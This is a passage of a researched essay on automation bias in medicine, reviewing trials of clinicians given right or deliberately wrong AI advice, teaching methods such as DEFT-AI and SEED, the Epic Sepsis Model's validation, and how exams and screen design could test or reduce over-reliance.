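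| | No AI | Access to GPT-4o | Unaltered GPT-4o advice | GPT-4o advice with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained physicians | 42.6% | 71.4% | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Untrained physicians | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The left-hand pair of scores comes from the earlier trial and the right-hand pair from the newer one. Comparing scores across the pairs is risky because the trials had separate groups of physicians, and any difference in the cases or the people would distort the comparison. For example, physicians who got AI advice that was wrong half the time scored 31 points higher than physicians with no AI, but that gap is not reliable evidence that the deliberately flawed advice helped.

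The lack of a group without AI training is the bigger problem. The team's later trial of a behavioral nudge, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also lacked one, since all 72 of its physicians had received AI training.

### Why the trials say nothing about the value of training

A course in AI literacy can be well worth having even if it doesn't make clinicians immune to automation bias. The physicians in the newer trial were not immune after 20 hours of teaching. AI-Rx, a health-care newsletter, took the trial to show that formal training does not prevent automation bias, which is true in this narrow sense but does not justify the newsletter's conclusion: "The solution isn't better education."

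The result from Lahore is equally consistent with the course helping, making no difference or doing harm, because it doesn't show how many points untrained physicians would have lost to the same planted errors. If they would have lost 28 points, the course halved the loss. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost seven, it made things worse.

The earlier trial doesn't show that AI training helps, although its abstract says the result underscores the "critical need for AI education" and LUMS's announcement calls training in how to evaluate AI output essential. All the physicians had taken the same training. Those with access to GPT-4o scored 71.4%, and those without it scored 42.6%, so the 27.5-point gain measures how much the chatbot helped trained physicians. Untrained physicians might have gained just as much from it, or much less.

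In a US trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) contrasts that result with newer work suggesting that LLMs may help more when clinicians also get AI literacy training. This could well be right, but comparing the US and Lahore trials does not establish it, because they used different models and took place in different health systems. The Lahore physicians also scored so low without AI that they had a lot of room to improve, with or without a course.

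### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

The closest thing to a randomized test of teaching is a test of a one-sentence warning. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments, all in a fictional medical setting, on whether a warning makes people less likely to follow wrong advice. In the first, 175 university students pretended to be clinicians and sorted tissue samples as positive or negative for Lyndsay syndrome, an invented disease that Matute and other colleagues also used in their drug experiments with physicians. The right answer depended only on whether a sample had more dark cells or more light ones, and the students had practiced until they could sort the samples correctly.

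The students then sorted 60 samples with an AI's suggestion above each. The AI was right on 50 and wrong on all ten samples in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. Before starting, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. Afterwards, all the students sorted another 25 samples without the AI.

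| What students read about the AI | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the hardest samples where the AI was right | Errors on the AI's problem samples after it was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Nothing | 29% | 5% | 19% |

Students who read about the 20% error rate made fewer than half as many mistakes when the AI was wrong as students who read nothing. They did about as well as the others when the AI was right, so the warning raised *r* without noticeably lowering *a*. In total, they made about 2.1 mistakes in 60 samples, compared with 3.4 for students who read nothing.

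The difference between the warned and unwarned students was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI's wrong suggestions, by which time the unwarned students had begun to follow the AI more. The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not significant, so it is unclear whether the wording mattered. The differences after the AI was removed were not significant either.

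The warning did not work simply by teaching students how often the AI failed. At the end, the students who had read nothing estimated its error rate at 22.3%, closer to the true 16.7% than the other two groups' estimates, but they had followed its wrong suggestions most often. They seem to have known roughly how reliable the AI was but not acted on that knowledge.

In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, a general warning about possible errors and bias, with no percentages, also made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. The third experiment added a group who worked without AI. The warning gave some protection, but people with AI support still made more errors than those without it.

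These results are encouraging for teaching, but the AI's answers were much easier to check than many clinical predictions are. Anyone who looked at a sample could see which color was more common, so people who doubted the AI could quickly find the right answer. A doctor who doubts a sepsis score often has no such quick check. A warning might only make that doctor more likely to reject advice in general, including some that is right.

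### Letting people see the AI fail

Another kind of teaching lets people experience the machine's failures before they have to rely on it. Most of the research on this comes from industrial psychology. A group in Berlin adapted a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm and diagnoses the fault, and the operator can check each diagnosis against gauges and graphs.

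*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom the researchers excluded for not following the procedure. Everyone was told during training that the aid could fail and that they should check it. Half then practiced with an aid that missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter made sure they knew it had. The others practiced with an aid that worked perfectly.

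When the aid first missed a fault in the main test, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures during practice. At the aid's next miss, the gap narrowed to 22% versus 18%, presumably because everyone had now seen it fail.

Experiencing missed alarms in training made students better at noticing missed alarms, but not at catching wrong diagnoses. When the aid named the wrong fault at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with about the same share in both groups. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid gave no alarm. A radiologist who has learned to question the AI's marks may therefore be little better at spotting cancers it leaves unmarked.

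*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports an experiment on whether 88 engineering students would follow wrong diagnoses from an automated aid. The researchers warned all the students to always cross-check the aid. It gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and gave everyone one at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not been given the earlier wrong diagnosis followed the final one (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%).

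Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses before the final, wrong one followed it no more often than students who had seen five. This weakens the worry that months of good advice make people careless, although two hours in a laboratory are a poor substitute for months in a hospital.

Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings that contradicted it, but four of the five seem not to have taken in what they saw. The same may have happened to some of the NHS mammogram readers, whose eye movements changed too little to explain the cancers they missed. If so, a course that tells clinicians to check more will not help those who already look in the right place.

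*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments are consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated, since some people still followed wrong advice after every kind of training. But a fall from 20.4% to 4.5% would be worthwhile if it also happened in hospitals.

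Nobody seems to know whether training would help clinicians catch AI's mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) recommends simulations in which clinicians receive deliberately wrong AI advice, but it does not test them. The students in Berlin also had gauges that could show whether the aid was right, and clinicians often have no such check.

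### Courses without a comparison group

In two recent studies, doctors or medical students learned about AI and then used it. Both studies measured performance before and after the teaching, but neither had a control group that went without it.

In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues (2026) tested 326 general practitioners and internists from 39 countries. The physicians took a multiple-choice test of clinical decisions, watched a 90-minute online course that told them to examine the AI's output and reasoning rather than simply accept it, and then took a similar test. Their average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share reaching the 80% pass mark rose from 6.4% to 58.6%.

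However, the physicians could use GPT-4 only in the second test. The gain of almost 21 points therefore combines any effect of the course with any effect of GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone could have produced most of it. The researchers took other precautions, such as swapping the questions between the two halves of the group for the second test, but these don't separate the two effects. Only a fifth of the eligible physicians who signed up finished, and they may have been the keenest.

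After the course, the physicians were more confident in AI's accuracy and more willing to use it with patients. That is useful if they had been rejecting good advice, but it is less clear that it prepares them to catch errors.

Qunaibi and colleagues considered a randomized trial but thought an untrained group would be impractical, because people had signed up to take the course and might have dropped out if they did not get it. A common solution to this problem is a waiting list, where the comparison group takes the test first and the course afterwards.

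Researchers have run randomized studies of AI teaching outside medicine. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared 141 people who played an LLM in training with 133 who did a different activity. The exercise raised scores on an AI literacy questionnaire to 55.22, compared with 51.44 in the comparison group. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, perhaps because both activities discussed AI's limitations. Without the comparison group, researchers would have attributed that fall to the exercise.

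Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, and then a diagnostic case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94.

Even straight after a lecture on AI's limitations, more than a quarter of the students whose accuracy changed became less accurate. Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change. They could tell that the AI had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate. The lecture may have kept the number of worse answers down to 26, or it may have had no effect. We cannot tell which from a single case without a comparison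 group that skipped the lecture. The weakest students gained most, but this is partly to be expected because they had the most room to improve.

### A trial that would answer the question

In the missing trial, researchers would recruit clinicians who had not studied AI and randomly assign half to an AI course and half to an equally long course on an unrelated topic. Everyone would then work through the same cases, some without AI, some with correct AI advice and some with incorrect AI advice. For each case with advice, they would record an answer before and after seeing the advice. The second group would take the AI course later.

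Recording both answers lets researchers count how often clinicians switch from a wrong answer to right advice, and how often they keep a right answer despite wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured both in 46 physicians, whose overall accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with an LLM. When the LLM's answer came with a citation that seemed to support it, physicians adopted right advice more often (77% of the time, up from 34%) but resisted wrong advice much less often (35%, down from 92%). A course could easily have the opposite effect, making clinicians more likely to resist wrong advice but less likely to adopt right advice. Researchers who counted only caught errors would judge that course a success.

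Total accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer of an AI's mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how much detail people saw about an AI's advice, which was right 75% of the time. With the fullest display, the share of decisions in which they correctly followed or rejected the advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. The increase came from following right advice more often (77.4%, up from 67.8%), while they rejected wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). In signal detection terms, their ability to tell right advice from wrong (*d′*) barely changed, from about 0.31 to 0.38, but their response bias (*c*) went from −0.31 to −0.56, which means they became more willing to accept advice whether it was right or wrong.

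The trial would also have to be larger than those in Lahore, because the harm from suspicion is harder to detect than the benefit. In the earlier hypothetical example, the course doubles *r* from 30% to 60%, and the AI is right 90% of the time. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level), detecting that improvement takes about 40 decisions on wrong advice in each group. A fall in *a* from 95% to 91.7% would cancel out this benefit, and detecting it takes about 875 decisions on right advice in each group. Both numbers would be higher in practice, because decisions by the same clinician tend to resemble each other.

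A trial the size of the Lahore one, with 22 physicians per group and six cases each, yields only 132 decisions per group. It could show that a course doubled the number of errors caught but fail to detect that the course did more harm than good. Sixty clinicians per group, each seeing 15 correct recommendations, would make 900 decisions, though the trial would need somewhat more clinicians to allow for similarity between decisions. That number is manageable, given that Qunaibi and colleagues had 326 physicians complete a course and two tests.

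Some of the wrong advice should be of a kind the course never mentioned. The Berlin experiments suggest that people may learn to catch only the failures they have practiced on, and hospitals cannot predict every way their software will fail. It would also help to repeat the test several months later without announcing that it concerns AI errors. Clinicians who have just finished a course on AI's mistakes will be looking for them, so a test given then is weak evidence of how they will treat the software on an ordinary day.

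## What should clinicians be taught, and how can the skill be tested?

Educators have proposed several methods for teaching clinicians to question AI advice, most of which have trainees compare the AI's answer with their own reasoning and with independent evidence. Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether any of these methods makes clinicians better at rejecting wrong advice or accepting right advice, but medical schools and hospitals have to teach something about AI now.

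### DEFT-AI, a routine for supervisors

Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) note in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* that many trainees in teaching hospitals are better at using LLMs than the doctors who supervise them. Being good with the tool doesn't guarantee good judgment about its answers. In one study they cite, more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong LLM answers to clinical scenarios.

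DEFT-AI extends an older teaching routine called DEFT (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching). Supervisors use DEFT-AI whenever a trainee has taken a judgment from software and nobody can fully retrace how the software reached it, so trusting the judgment requires a "leap of faith". *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of the DEFT-AI article, describes the steps in some detail.

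1. Diagnosis. The trainee explains how they made sense of the patient's problem and which diagnoses they considered. The supervisor also asks which AI tool they used, what they typed into it and whether its answer added to their reasoning or replaced it.
2. Evidence. The trainee gives the findings for and against the diagnosis. The supervisor asks how the AI might have reached its answer, what its limits are and what evidence supports using it for this purpose.
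3. Feedback. The trainee says what they missed, both about the patient and in their use of the AI, and the supervisor responds.
4. Teaching. The supervisor fills the gaps, perhaps with a guideline on the disease or advice on writing a better prompt.
5. Recommendation. The supervisor says how the trainee should use AI from now on, which can range from supervised practice to independent use.

For risky or uncertain tasks, Abdulnour and colleagues recommend that clinicians work as "centaurs", handing the AI defined pieces of work, such as drafting written material for patients, and keeping decisions like the diagnosis for themselves. For well-defined tasks where little can go wrong, they recommend working as "cyborgs", who go through every step with the AI, prompting and revising along the way.

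DEFT-AI is still a proposal, but it has spread quickly. Teachers at the University of California, San Francisco, can learn it from the university's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI*. The American Academy of Allergy, Asthma & Immunology's *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026) recommends it to doctors who train specialists.

The central idea of *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) is that trainees learn more from questions than from answers. The nearest thing to a test of this idea is an experiment it describes, by Fan and colleagues, with fourth-year medical students in China. One AI tutor gave answers on request. Another never gave answers and only prompted students to talk through their thinking. A separate group had no AI. A week after access to the tutors ended, the students tried to diagnose one difficult case. Of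 those who had started with the questioning tutor alone, 24.6% got it right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those without AI.

This result is encouraging for anyone who teaches by asking questions. But it comes from a single case, and the analysis left out about a fifth of the 496 randomly assigned students. The students also diagnosed the case without AI, so the result is some evidence about learning to diagnose but very little about catching an AI's mistakes.

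### The woman with drooping eyelids

Bihorac, a physician who teaches AI in medicine, also retells one of the cases in which the Lahore researchers planted an error. A 55-year-old woman has drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, and weakness that worsens during the day. A blood test has found antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles.

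The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die. It cited an electromyogram, a recording of the muscles' electrical activity, as evidence, but the case given to the physicians didn't include one. The mix-up would be serious for a real patient, because myasthenia usually responds to treatment and ALS is usually fatal within a few years.

Suppose a resident brings the diagnosis of ALS to a supervisor who uses DEFT-AI. The supervisor first asks for the resident's own list of possible diagnoses. Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care's *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), a blog summary for psychologists, recommends doing this before the trainee reveals what the AI said. If myasthenia was on the list, the resident has to explain what changed their mind, which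 was probably the electromyogram. If the resident had no list, the supervisor learns that they relied on the AI for the diagnosis.

In the evidence step, the supervisor asks which findings point to ALS and where each one is in the record. The resident looks for the electromyogram and cannot find it, which exposes the error. This check requires no knowledge of neurology, so a second-year student could do it as well as a consultant.

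But a missing test shows only that the AI invented its evidence, not that its diagnosis is wrong. To rule out the diagnosis, the supervisor needs a question like the one Bihorac would ask on rounds: "What do you make of the drooping eyelids?" Myasthenia explains the drooping eyelids, the antibodies and why the weakness grows during the day. ALS usually spares the muscles that lift the eyelids, and it doesn't explain the other two findings.

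In the remaining steps, the resident recognizes that they relied on a test result without opening it. The supervisor explains how an LLM can make up a plausible test that nobody ordered, and reviews how to tell the two diseases apart. The recommendation might be to keep using the AI for ideas but to find every result it cites in the record before presenting the case.

Abdulnour and colleagues also suggest asking the AI to "think out loud", which they expect to make its reasoning easier to assess. In this case, that might well have made things worse, because the AI's main reason for suggesting ALS was the invented test. A resident who asked for more detail could have received a convincing description of the test's results. An explanation would have helped only if someone had then checked it against the record.

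Tracing each finding is also easier in a written case, which fits on a page or two, than in a hospital. A real patient's electromyogram might be in another hospital's system or a scanned letter, and a resident who can't find it may assume that it exists somewhere. The check also fails if the AI cites only real findings but leaves out the antibodies. The resident would then need enough medical knowledge to notice what was missing.

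### SEED, for when the trainee and the software disagree

*When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (Heslin, 2026) proposes a method for cases where the software's recommendation differs from the trainee's. Samita Heslin, an emergency physician at Stony Brook University, calls it SEED, for surface, explore, evaluate and decide. In one of her invented cases, a medical student wants to send a 52-year-old woman with chest pain home with a cardiology appointment. The software rates the woman's risk as "intermediate" and recommends admitting her for repeated blood tests.

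At the surface stage, the supervisor brings out the disagreement by asking the student to explain their plan and how it differs from the software's. At the explore stage, the supervisor asks what each plan was based on. The student relied on a normal electrocardiogram and on the pain, which was sharp, changed with position and came back when the student pressed on the chest. The software had processed the complaint "chest pain" and may have had no information about what the student found by touch.

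At the evaluate stage, the student considers what could happen if either plan is wrong, how sure they are and what would change their mind. A missed heart attack is far worse than an unnecessary night in hospital, so the student might reasonably accept the software's plan even if they think it overrates the risk. At the decide stage, the student chooses a plan, records their reasons, explains the choice to the patient and plans follow-up. The clinician remains responsible for the decision whether or not it follows the software's advice.

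Under SEED, a disagreement can arise without anyone having made a mistake. In another of Heslin's cases, a resident wants to treat a 68-year-old man's pneumonia with tablets at home, but the AI recommends admission because it estimates a 23% chance that home treatment will fail. The resident could accept that estimate and still think the risk is acceptable. Asking the patient might then settle the disagreement, but more checking would not.

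SEED's weakness is that it starts only when the clinician and the AI disagree. A resident who has already adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis has no disagreement to discuss, nor does a radiologist who missed a cancer because the software marked nothing. DEFT-AI covers more of these cases because any use of AI can trigger it. SEED would probably work best with trainees who write down their own assessment before looking at the software's.

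Heslin says short exchanges during ordinary work can be enough, which matters in an emergency department. She describes SEED as a proposal and calls for studies to test whether it is practical and whether trainees learn from it.

### Questions borrowed from evidence-based medicine

Doctors who learn evidence-based medicine are already taught to judge research by asking whether a study is real and relevant, how strong it is, and whether its patients were like their own. Daniel Novak, who teaches at the University of California, Riverside, applies these questions to AI output in the Harvard Macy Institute's *How Evidence-Based Medicine Can Provide Solutions for AI's Most Common Errors*.

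His students keep a verification table with a row for each claim the AI makes. They record the cited source, its type and whether it supports the claim. This guards against invented references and real ones that say something else. The work is dull, as Novak admits, but it matters because physicians in the experiment on false reliance described earlier resisted wrong LLM advice far less often when it came with a citation that seemed to support it. Students using the table would also have caught the invented electromyogram, provided that they listed the AI's claims about the patient as well as those about the literature.

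Students then ask how good the evidence is for each remaining claim. An LLM can write as smoothly about results from a handful of patients as about a large randomized trial, so smooth prose is not a sign of good evidence.

In Novak's most unusual exercise, the "majority report", students run the same prompt several times in different AI systems and vary details such as the patient's race, age or sex. If the recommendation changes in a way the evidence doesn't justify, they have found a possible bias. The exercise seems better at revealing unreliable answers than at confirming sound ones, because AI systems learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistake. Students also need to know the evidence already, since a patient's age or sex often should change the treatment.

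All this takes time. Novak opens with the example of a sleep-deprived intern who consults a chatbot at two in the morning. The intern is unlikely to query several systems and fill in a table, but she might open the one reference her next decision depends on.

Novak has built a five-module online course around these exercises. In the final project, trainees check an AI's answer claim by claim, look for bias and explain the evidence to a patient. *Prompt, But Verify* describes a plan to evaluate the course by marking trainees' work and giving them a 31-question survey before and after, but it reports no results.

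### What nobody can see from the bedside

All of these methods examine one answer about one patient. Some of the most important facts about an AI system appear only across thousands of patients, and the Epic Sepsis Model is the clearest example.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the independent evaluation mentioned at the start, put the model's discrimination at 0.63. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model 1.

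Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospital stays. Combined with the earlier figures (a third of cases caught, about 88% of alerts false), this rate gives roughly the following results per 1,000 stays.

| | Developed sepsis | Did not develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 23 | 170 |
| Model raised no alert | 47 | 760 |

A nurse who responds to ten of these alerts will find, on average, about one patient with sepsis. Ten alerts are too few to judge the model by, though the result might make her suspicious of it. If the alerts were right twice as often, she would still have about a one-in-four chance of finding no more than one correct alert in ten. The 47 missed patients are even harder to notice, because staff diagnose and treat them in the usual way and have no particular reason to look up what the software predicted.

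Reading the developer's figures would not have helped much either. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic reported discrimination between 0.76 and 0.83, while independent studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 averaged 0.65. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers who tested the model attributed the gap to how each side defined the onset and timing of sepsis, without accusing Epic of faulty analysis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

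The Epic sepsis model's performance also depends on the hospital. It did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The new version outperformed the old one at every site, with discrimination ranging from 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Epic told them that more than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025.

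Even with the better version, a clinician cannot tell what a score means without local figures. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan would have to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. A score of 20 would be well above Michigan's threshold but well below Emory's.

The new version also cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis therefore had no reliable score before they met the criteria for the disease. Anyone who knows this will not take the absence of an alert in the first hour as reassurance, but showing how often it matters required a study of thousands of patients.

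### Dividing the work between the course and the hospital

A course can teach clinicians to answer questions about the patient in front of them, but the hospital has to answer those about the software's track record.

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the finding that the AI cites in this patient's record? | Clinician |
| Does anything about this patient count against the advice? | Clinician |
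| Does the cited study exist, and does it support the claim? | Clinician |
| How often are the alerts right in this hospital? | Hospital |
| How many cases does the software miss? | Hospital |
| Does it do worse for some groups of patients? | Hospital |
| Has an update changed any of these answers? | Hospital |

Some proposed curricula ask too much of individual clinicians. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) lists the skills clinicians need, including interpreting a model's accuracy figures, recognizing when an AI is making things up and comparing a vendor's claims with published research. These are reasonable to teach, but the list also includes auditing alerts for differences between groups of patients, which a doctor who sees a few alerts a week cannot do. Abdulnour and colleagues more realistically argue that most teachers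 and trainees cannot fully evaluate an AI tool and should concentrate on judging its output.

That advice doesn't help with the Epic Sepsis Model, because a sepsis score comes with no claims to trace or references to open. A clinician can do little with it except examine the patient. It would help if the hospital told clinicians how reliable the alerts are, for example "one alert in eight is a real case, and the software misses two cases in three". The course then has to teach clinicians to examine a flagged patient but not start treatment on the alert alone, and never to treat the lack of an alert as reassurance.

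Students can learn why such figures matter by studying specific products. In *A Case-Based Framework for Teaching Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medical Education*, medical students write teaching cases about AI tools in clinical use, such as software that reads retinal images. They must work out what the tool is for, how it works and what a clinic would need to use it. Other students then discuss the cases.

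### What schools ask of their students

The University of British Columbia (UBC) has set rules for medical students as well as offering teaching materials. Its Faculty of Medicine's *Generative AI in Clinical Reasoning & Documentation* (2026) tells students not to enter identifiable patient information into AI platforms, not to use AI to write or edit clinical notes, and not to have it produce diagnoses or treatment plans independently. Students in their first three years may not independently use AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a note. Fourth-year students need explicit approval and the patient's consent to use them. The guide also warns that "AI assistance" is no defense for an error.

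UBC turns DEFT-AI into questions that students ask themselves, starting with which diagnoses they had listed before using AI. The most useful may be "Can I defend this verbally to my preceptor?", because a student who accepted the AI's diagnosis of ALS would struggle to explain the eyelid findings. But a supervisor can notice a gap that the student doesn't know is there, while students who question themselves rely on the same knowledge they had when they missed the error.

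The guide's rules mostly cover when students may use AI, and it includes no test of whether they can spot a wrong answer. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou writes that health professionals more generally seldom have to show that they can evaluate an AI model for themselves. Residency programs have also had little practical guidance. *A Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* notes that much of the writing for them described what AI could do or raised concerns, without telling teachers what to do day to day. It also mentions that the Association of American Medical Colleges had offered principles for responsible AI use that ChatGPT wrote and people then edited.

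Standards for particular tasks are starting to appear. *From authoring to editing* proposes treating the review of AI-written notes as a clinical skill with its own exercises and measures. Before their hospital placements, students would look for factual errors, omissions and invented details in notes from simulated consultations. They would then apply the skill on the wards.

### An exam with planted errors

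Asking clinicians to rate their own skill is the easiest way to test it, but also an unreliable one. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou reports that people consistently overestimate themselves on the standard questionnaire about finding and using health information online, and that no validated test of AI skills in health care exists. Hayden and colleagues found that the medical students they tested were also poor at judging whether an AI had helped them.

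A better exam would give candidates cases in which some of the AI's advice is right and some is wrong. The Lahore trial offers a starting point. Hayden and colleagues' exercise also collects an answer before the candidate uses the AI, which the Lahore cases did not. Without that answer, an examiner can't tell whether a doctor missed myasthenia because they deferred to the AI or would have missed it anyway.

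Like a trial, the exam needs separate scores for right and wrong AI advice, or a candidate could pass by rejecting everything. A single overall score can also hide the harm done by wrong advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found that AI feedback raised students' accuracy by 4.4 points overall. Their accuracy rose by 13.0 points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 when it was wrong. Across all participants, accuracy rose by 13.4 points and fell by 4.8, so students benefited from right advice about as much as participants overall but were more easily misled by wrong advice.

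Candidates should also have to give reasons. A candidate who rejects ALS because the electromyogram isn't in the record has shown a skill that will be useful again, while one who rejects it because "AI is often wrong" was right only by luck and will probably reject good advice for the same reason. The Lahore markers already gave points for evidence for and against each diagnosis, so asking for reasons would need only a small change to their marking scheme.

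Grading one person fairly takes many cases. In the Lahore trial, each physician in the group with planted errors got three flawed recommendations, which is enough to compare groups but far too few to pass or fail an individual. A doctor who catches 80% of errors would catch all three only about half the time. If a test had 40 flawed cases and required doctors to catch at least 28, about 4% of doctors who catch 80% of errors would fail, and about 13% of those who catch only 60% would pass. Adding 40 cases with sound advice would bring the test to almost 17 hours at the Lahore pace of six cases in 75 minutes. Schools would have to use much shorter cases or spread the test over several years of training.

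Spreading the testing over several years would also let examiners vary the share of errors from one session to the next and include some sessions with none. When half of the advice in an exam is wrong, candidates soon learn to distrust all of it.

Some cases should test what candidates do when the AI raises no alert. An examiner might show a scan on which the software has marked nothing, or a patient with early signs of sepsis and a low risk score. Examiners should mark these cases separately because skill at catching wrong answers may not carry over to them, as in the Berlin experiments.

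Heslin also suggests assessing trainees at work, with a form on which supervisors record how a trainee responds to an AI's recommendation. Trainees would then face the interruptions and time pressure that an exam leaves out. But on the ward, nobody has planted the errors, so the supervisor may not know that the AI is wrong either. Supervisors can record whether a trainee looked for the electromyogram, but measuring how often trainees catch mistakes requires cases with known answers.

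## Can the order of work and the design of the screen do what training cannot?

The evidence for changing how clinicians receive AI advice is still thin, but it is better than the evidence for training. In the most encouraging trial, physicians' scores rose by 7.6 points when the screen showed ChatGPT's general accuracy and a colored warning light beside its advice. Other changes made clinicians less likely to follow AI advice whether it was right or wrong, which training them to be suspicious can also do.

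Changing the screen is attractive because it doesn't rely on clinicians remembering what they were taught. A resident who has learned to list their own diagnoses before looking at the AI's may not bother at the end of a long shift. Software can hide the AI's answer until the resident has typed in their own.

### Answering before the AI does

Hiding the answer is an example of *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting people as they make a decision so that they think the problem through. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs already do this in medicine. With AI, the best-known form requires clinicians to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

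In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of delaying a simulated AI's suggestion. They asked 199 online workers to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a better one. One group chose first and could revise their choice after seeing the suggestion, another waited 30 seconds for it, and a third had to click a button to see it. Overall, these groups relied less on wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced this reliance, and the designs mainly helped those who enjoy effortful thinking.

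The evidence from specialists is less encouraging. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings along with the image, and the rest recorded their own first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers when it disagreed, even though the AI outperformed the radiologists. Seeing its findings from the start improved accuracy only slightly, because the radiologists also adopted its mistakes.

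Physicians also deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgment, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. But cognitive forcing doesn't always weaken the AI's influence. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

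### Who should go first when the AI writes its advice?

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders using a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six vignettes in an hour. Twenty-seven read the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references, then pasted their answers into the AI and could revise them after reading its response. The AI could also compare its reasoning with the physician's and comment on both.

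| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing any AI advice | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after seeing the AI's response | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (the confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was large enough to detect only differences of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

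With an AI this accurate, letting it answer first may well be the better choice. But the researchers planted no errors in its advice, and when the AI outscores the physicians, almost anything that makes them agree with it will raise their scores. The trial is therefore weak evidence on which order helps physicians catch wrong advice. Some advice did harm. Among the 146 cases that physicians answered first, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

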